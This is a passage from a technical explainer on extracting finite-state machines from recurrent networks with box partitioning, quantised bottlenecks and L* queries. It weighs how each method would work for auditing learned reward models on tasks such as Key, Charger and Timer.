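The number of states needed depends on how the machine is defined. In *RM-VLM*, the reward depends only on the old and new machine states. With only the states "no key" and "key", a step taken with the key would go from "key" to "key" both inside and outside the treasure zone, and would have to get the same reward in both places. That definition therefore needs three states: no key, key outside the treasure zone, and key inside it. A *Moore machine*, which attaches an output to each state, also needs three.

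### Dividing the memory into boxes

One way to extract a machine is to divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as a state. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for networks trained to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each of the $N$ hidden values into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ boxes.
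2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and feed in each possible symbol. Each box reached for the first time becomes a state of the machine.
3. Repeat from each new state, using the first hidden state that landed in its box. If a symbol leads to a box already visited, record the transition and go no further along that path.
4. When no new boxes appear, merge the states that no later input could tell apart.

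In their worked example, a network with two hidden values learned to reject strings containing three 0s in a row. Dividing each value's range into $q = 3$ intervals gave nine boxes, of which the search visited six. Merging leaves four states, which record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or has already been rejected.

Different values of $q$ can give different machines. Omlin and Giles raised $q$ from 2 and kept the first machine that classified every training string correctly. They tested this on a random target machine with 10 states, using 25 networks for each amount of training data. The table gives the average error on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols.

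| Training strings | Network's error | Extracted machine's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 60.2% | 41.7% |

The extracted machines were more accurate than the networks they came from. Omlin and Giles explain that a network's internal states become unstable on long strings, and that extraction removes this instability. This helps someone who wants to know the rule behind the data, but it is a problem for someone checking a reward model, because the agent will train on the network's rewards, including any errors the machine does not reproduce.

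The extracted machine could omit the Key fault. Once the agent is in the treasure zone without the key, another step there moves the hidden state only slightly. If the state stays in the same box, the method records a loop and stops following that path. In the extracted machine, waiting without the key would never earn reward, although the network's memory eventually drifts to "has key".

Researchers have also grouped hidden states with clustering algorithms instead of dividing them into equal boxes. This relies on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the "clustering hypothesis", the assumption that a trained network's hidden states form groups that match the states of the smallest correct machine. If a group is too broad, the same symbol can lead from it to two different groups, so the extracted machine is not deterministic.

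### Building the boxes into the network

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, put the discrete states inside the network. They worked with policies, which output actions, and not with reward models. After training a recurrent policy, they ran it and recorded its hidden states. They then trained a *quantised bottleneck network* to compress each hidden state into a code and reconstruct it:

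$$b(x) = D\big(\text{quantize}(E(x))\big).$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the hidden state $x$, the middle step rounds every entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the hidden state. A second bottleneck does the same for the features of the current observation. Koul and colleagues inserted both into the policy and, where performance dropped, trained the combined network further to imitate the original policy. They then ran the combined network again, listed every code that appeared, tabulated the transitions between codes and merged equivalent states.

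The table below gives results for six Atari games. Koul and colleagues tried four bottleneck sizes per game, and only the highest-scoring one is shown, or the one with the smallest final machine where scores tied.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
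| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In the Pong machine, each observation symbol led to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the policy didn't use its memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions. It would be useful to check a reward model in the same way. If its machine behaved like the Pong one, the memory would make no difference to the rewards, and a one-step model would do as well.

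The failures came from rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The bottlenecks reconstructed that moment poorly, so the machine never pressed the button and the game timed out. Waiting in the treasure zone without the key was probably also rare in Early and colleagues' training data, so a bottleneck trained on similar episodes could also reconstruct it poorly.

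Discrete memory also makes formal checks possible. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the bottleneck method to turn recurrent policies into finite-state controllers. A bottleneck with three units, each with three possible values, allows at most $3^3 = 27$ memory states.

### Asking the network questions

The third approach infers a machine without starting from the hidden states. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use only a network's inputs and outputs, because restricting the clusters can produce a machine that doesn't match the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use *L\**, an algorithm that learns a machine by asking a teacher whether given sequences are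 accepted and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is incorrect, the teacher provides a sequence that the machine gets wrong. The trained network acts as the teacher.

Suppose a reward model has learned the key task, and L\* queries it on whether the last step of a sequence earned a reward. The answer is no for any single step, whether in the key zone, the treasure zone or elsewhere, so L\* proposes a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The sequence "key, treasure" is a counterexample because it does earn one. L\* then also checks whether a further step in the treasure zone would earn a reward.

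| Sequence so far | Rewarded now? | Rewarded if the next step is in the treasure zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Treasure | No | No |
| Key | No | Yes |
| Key, treasure | Yes | Yes |

Sequences with the same answers share a state. "Nothing" and "treasure" match, so there are three states, as in the Moore machine.

The second kind of question is hard to answer because nobody can test every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a rough division of the network's hidden states, which begins as a single region. They run any sequence on which the two differ through the network. If the proposed machine is wrong, they give L\* the sequence as a counterexample. If the division is wrong, they split one of its regions in two. The comparison ends when no difference is found or time runs out. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the machine matches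 the network, but every state in the machine reflects a real difference in the network's outputs.

The method worked well on small problems. It recovered the correct machine for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each, and the exact target for 36 of 54 networks trained on small random languages. In one set of nine networks with 10-state targets, most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method with $q = 2$ failed to produce a complete machine in 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

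The method also found faults that ordinary testing missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted strings with no @ sign. L\* couldn't extract a usable machine from this network. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set.

The Key fault would have a similar effect. If the memory drifted to "has key" after 30 steps in the treasure zone, an exact machine would need about 30 extra states to count those steps. A search would find the fault only if it reached sequences of that length. It would then return a much larger machine than expected, and the counterexample would show where the fault was.

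### Fifty-one levels of charge

The key task is easy to write as a finite-state machine because its memory has only two values. In Charger, the charge has 51 possible levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Each level earns a different reward in the treasure zone, so an exact machine needs 51 states.

The same calculation for all five of Early and colleagues' tasks, based on their published rules and letting the reward depend on both the machine's state and the current step, gives these sizes:

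| Task | What the states record | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Whether the agent has the key | 2 |
| Charger | The charge | 51 |
| Timer | Time elapsed, up to 50 steps | 51 |
| Lunar Lander | Steps on the pad, up to 50 | 51 |
| Moving | Position and direction of the treasure zone | 80 |

Timer shows why groups on a plot aren't the same as states. Its reward rule has only two phases, before and after the switch, but a machine with only two states can't count the 50 steps before the switch.

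A smaller machine for Charger is a poor approximation. With six states, it can count at most five charging steps in a row, because the sixth must lead to a state it has already visited. Suppose it then stays in its last state, which covers every charge from 0.10 to 1 and might give the middle value, 0.55, as its reward. An agent trained on this machine would leave the charging zone after five steps. If it starts in the charging zone and crossing to the treasure takes 4 of the 100 steps, it earns a true reward of $91 \times 0.10 = 9.1$. The best plan, charging for 48 steps, earns $48 \times 0.96 \approx 46$.

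Dividing the charge into equal bands doesn't help. Suppose a network stored the charge as a single number and the boxes were wider than 0.02. The first charging step would stay inside the first box, Omlin and Giles's method would record a loop, and the extracted machine would never charge. A machine that moved up one band with a probability of 1 in 10 at each charging step would need five moves to reach full charge. That would take the correct 50 steps on average, but with a standard deviation of about 21.

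In tasks like this, a counter describes the memory better than a list of states does. The curve in the Timer plot is closer to a counter than a 51-state machine would be.

### What is harder with a reward model

The extraction methods rely on discrete outputs, which a reward model trained on returns doesn't have. Weiss and colleagues' networks output yes or no, and Koul and colleagues' policies output one of a few actions. A reward model outputs real numbers, and might give 0.97 for one treasure step and 1.02 for the next. If every different output counted as a different state, the machine would grow without limit, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

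*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which delivering gold earns 1 point and delivering platinum earns 1.1. Ignoring differences of 0.1 would merge these two rewards. In Charger, neighbouring levels differ by 0.02, while the CSC model's typical error per step is about 0.03, so its single-step rewards can't reliably separate all 51 levels.

The inputs are also a problem, because a reward machine takes events such as "in the key zone", while the reward model receives coordinates without any indication of which places matter. L\* needs a list of events to start. The second bottleneck in Koul and colleagues' method creates its own symbols, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Koul and colleagues hadn't done this in full for any of the Atari games, and the smallest Boxing machine had 79 symbols.

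*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the events and the transitions together, without a recurrent network. It gives an automatic solver logical constraints based on pairs of trajectories that must lead to different machine states. Segment labels could sometimes supply such pairs. In the key-and-treasure task, the same steps in segment Y earn 10 points after one opening and 0 after another, so the two openings must lead to different states. Such exact matches would be rare with continuous positions and noisy labels. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning a reward machine from examples quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or events grows.

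A machine that copies a reward model faithfully would also copy its errors in the step rewards. If the machine's transitions are right, these errors can be corrected by refitting the rewards to the episode returns. With the transitions fixed, each return is a sum of unknown rewards, with one unknown for each combination of state and event. The key task has two states and three events, so there are only six unknowns to fit to thousands of returns, and Charger has 153. If the refitted machine's errors on held-out returns are similar to the LSTM's, the machine can replace the LSTM, and its memory wouldn't drift during long waits.

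A designer who already knows the machine doesn't need to extract it, and can learn a reward function from it instead. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use a given automaton to rank trajectories, then learn a reward function from the rankings.
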